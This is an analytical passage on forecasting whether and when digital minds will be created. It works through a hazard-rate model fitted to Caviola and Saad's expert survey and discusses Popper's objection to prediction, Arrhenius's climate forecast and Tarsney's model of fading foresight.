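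Even if we can't predict when a technology will arrive, we can argue that somebody will probably build it eventually if it is possible and people want it. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a version of this argument for digital minds. They thought civilisation would probably last long enough to have far more knowledge and computing power, and that somebody would then build an emulation or some other digital mind. They expected demand from people who want companions, digital children or copies of themselves, and from people who are just curious. Because one successful builder is enough, preventing digital minds requires everyone who could build one to keep holding back.

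The hazard rate is the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Even an event with a low hazard rate becomes likely over a long enough period. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a century and a 95 per cent chance within three centuries.

A forecast this far ahead may fail because something stops the work for good or because people stop wanting the result. Nobody now tries very hard to fulfil Boyle's wish for gigantic size and great strength, because machines do the heavy lifting. If AI companions that feel nothing satisfy their users, there may be little demand for ones that feel. Bernal thought human desires were even harder to predict than physics or biology. Bans can also last. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but thirty years later nobody is known to have cloned a person.

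A small model combines these points:

P(by T) = p × h/(h + c) × (1 − e^(−(h + c)T)).

Here p is the chance that digital minds are possible. If they are, h is the yearly chance that somebody creates the first one, and c is the yearly chance of a catastrophe or lasting ban that rules them out. The chance that neither has happened after T years is e^(−(h + c)T), so the last bracket is the chance that one of them has. The fraction h/(h + c) is the chance that creation comes first. As T grows, the probability approaches a ceiling of p × h/(h + c). (Strictly, h and c are continuous rates, but for small values they are almost the same as yearly chances.)

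The table shows some results if p is 90 per cent.

| h | c | Within 25 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5% | 54% | 79% | 80% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 19% | 47% | 60% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 20% | 55% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 4% | 13% | 26% |

In the first row, the probability barely rises after a century. By then the forecast depends on whether digital minds are possible and whether creation or catastrophe comes first, and trends in computing prices hardly matter. The two middle rows differ only in c, which changes the 25-year forecast by about one point but the chance of a digital mind ever existing by 22 points. In the last row, digital minds are probably possible and people are trying to build them, yet they probably never exist. The claim about "enough time" therefore requires both a high p and an h well above c.

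### Fitting the model to the experts' answers

The specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey gave median probabilities of 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Counting from 2025, those dates are 25 and 75 years away. Let x be e^(−25(h + c)), the chance that neither creation nor catastrophe has happened by 2050. Dividing the model's probability for 2100 by its probability for 2050 gives

(1 − x³)/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² = 65/50 = 1.3.

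The solution is x = 0.24, so h + c is about 5.7 per cent a year. The ceiling is 50/(1 − 0.24), or about 66 per cent. The same curve gives 16 per cent by 2030 and 38 per cent by 2040, close to the participants' medians of 20 and 40 per cent.

By 2100 the constant-rate curve has almost reached its ceiling, which leaves less than one percentage point for later years. But the participants' median was 65 per cent for a digital mind existing by 2100 and 73 per cent for one ever existing. A constant rate can't produce both a fast start and an eight-point rise after 2100. If the ceiling is 73 per cent and the ratio of h to c stays fixed, h + c has to average about 4.6 per cent a year until 2050 and 2.1 per cent a year from 2050 to 2100.

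Assuming a constant rate also requires a lot of pessimism. With the participants' median of 90 per cent for p, a ceiling of 66 per cent makes h about 4.2 per cent and c about 1.5 per cent a year. Tarsney believes the most pessimistic estimate in the academic literature is the astronomer Martin Rees's, which gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of not surviving the next century. At a constant rate, that is 0.69 per cent a year, less than half of c. Lasting bans also count towards c, so 1.5 per cent is not impossible, but the falling rate is easier to believe because it makes c about 0.9 per cent a year before 2050 and 0.4 per cent afterwards.

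All of this treats the medians as if one person had given them, but the difference between two medians may not match the median of the individual differences. Suppose three people put the chance of a digital mind by 2100 at 60, 65 and 80 per cent, and the chance of one ever existing at 65, 90 and 80 per cent respectively. The medians are 65 and 80, which suggests a 15 per cent chance that the first arrives after 2100. But taken person by person, that chance is 5, 25 and 0 per cent, with a median of 5.

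Averages don't have this problem if the same people answer every question, because the difference between two averages is then the average difference. Caviola and Saad's participants averaged 48.8 per cent by 2050, 62.6 per cent by 2100 and 70.7 per cent ever. The same calculation with these figures gives a rate of 5.9 per cent a year and a ceiling of 63 per cent, again about seven points too low. The falling rate is therefore not just a result of using medians.

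The forecast yearly chance of success can fall over time even if no one expects research to slow down. Suppose a forecaster thinks creating a digital mind is equally likely to be easy, with a 10 per cent chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1 per cent chance. The average is 5.5 per cent. If 25 years pass without success, the problem is probably hard, and the average falls to about 1.8 per cent, although neither yearly chance has changed. When we average the forecasts of people who disagree, the combined figure falls in the same way, even if each person believes in a constant yearly chance.

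### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper would have objected to putting any number on h. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will learn later. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the second premise with the wheel. To predict its invention, someone in the Stone Age would have to explain what a wheel is, and would then already have invented it.

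Popper's argument counts against forecast dates for digital minds, because many of them depend on discoveries that nobody has made. For example, nobody knows how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, so nobody can say how many steps remain. The argument also explains some omissions in old predictions. Bernal admitted that he could not include unimagined discoveries, and that one of them might change the whole course of development, but he thought that giving up for this reason would mean giving up prediction altogether.

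People can often describe what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. Boyle could wish for flight without understanding wings, and a forecaster can predict a copy of a brain that behaves like the original without being able to build one. Gordon Moore predicted how many components engineers would fit on a chip ten years later without knowing how those chips would be designed. MacIntyre's example, the wheel, is unusually hard to predict because describing a wheel is nearly the same as designing it. Popper allowed some social predictions, such as an economic theory's prediction of what will happen under certain conditions. He ruled out predicting developments to the extent that new knowledge affects them.

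Bernal thought that forecasters can predict development within a single field fairly well, but not its rate. Because fields affect one another, errors in their rates make the combined picture less certain the further ahead one looks. This suggests forecasting the direction of change without dating it.

In 1896, the chemist Svante Arrhenius understood the physics of global warming far better than he could foresee how much fuel people would burn. The essay *The Future Through Yesterday* asks what a reader that year could have learned about the next century from his paper. He calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. He was right about the direction, and his figure was only about twice the present central estimate. But he expected burning coal to take thousands of years to have much effect, and the concentration of carbon dioxide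 has already risen by more than 40 per cent since his paper.

The direction of change is harder to establish for digital minds. Arrhenius could rely on measurements of how gases absorb heat, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a system is getting closer to having experiences. Computers are becoming more capable and brain maps more complete, but this is progress towards a digital mind only if the right computation or organisation is enough for experience.

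### How fast does foresight fade?

Tarsney's model is about a related problem: how far into the future somebody can expect an action to make a difference. Suppose an action raises the probability that the world enters some lasting state by p (a different p from the one above), and that being in that state is worth v(t) in year t. Each year there is a chance r that some other event makes the action irrelevant. For example, an effort to prevent one catastrophe makes no further difference if another catastrophe would have killed everyone anyway. The expected value of the action is then

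p × ∫ v(t)e^(−rt) dt.

If v stays constant, this comes to pv/r, so halving r doubles the value. Tarsney also considers a version in which people spread through space, which makes v grow enormously. He compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of extinction with spending it on vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives. If p is two in a hundred trillion, reducing the risk does better when r is below about 0.0135 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance that the action still matters halves in about 5,000 years.

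The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no one thinking rationally about consequences would rely on a forecast reaching beyond a few centuries. Tarsney's result shows that fading predictability doesn't by itself justify disregarding more distant consequences, because a very large outcome can matter even if it is very unlikely. He is uneasy about this because, on some plausible assumptions, the conclusion depends on tiny chances of astronomical benefits.

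The formula in Tarsney's model is useful for forecasting if r is redefined as the yearly chance that the reason for a forecast stops applying. Tarsney's own r doesn't measure forecasting error, because a forecaster doesn't need to influence the future. A price trend with a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year will probably not last a century. A very stable human desire might have only a 0.1 per cent chance of disappearing each year, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. The laws of nature presumably won't change at all.

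A forecast that digital minds will eventually exist can stay reliable for longer than a forecast of when they will arrive, because it depends less on trends. It is still uncertain because digital minds may not be possible. That uncertainty is no greater for more distant dates, but it doesn't shrink with time either unless someone finds a way to tell whether a computer feels anything.
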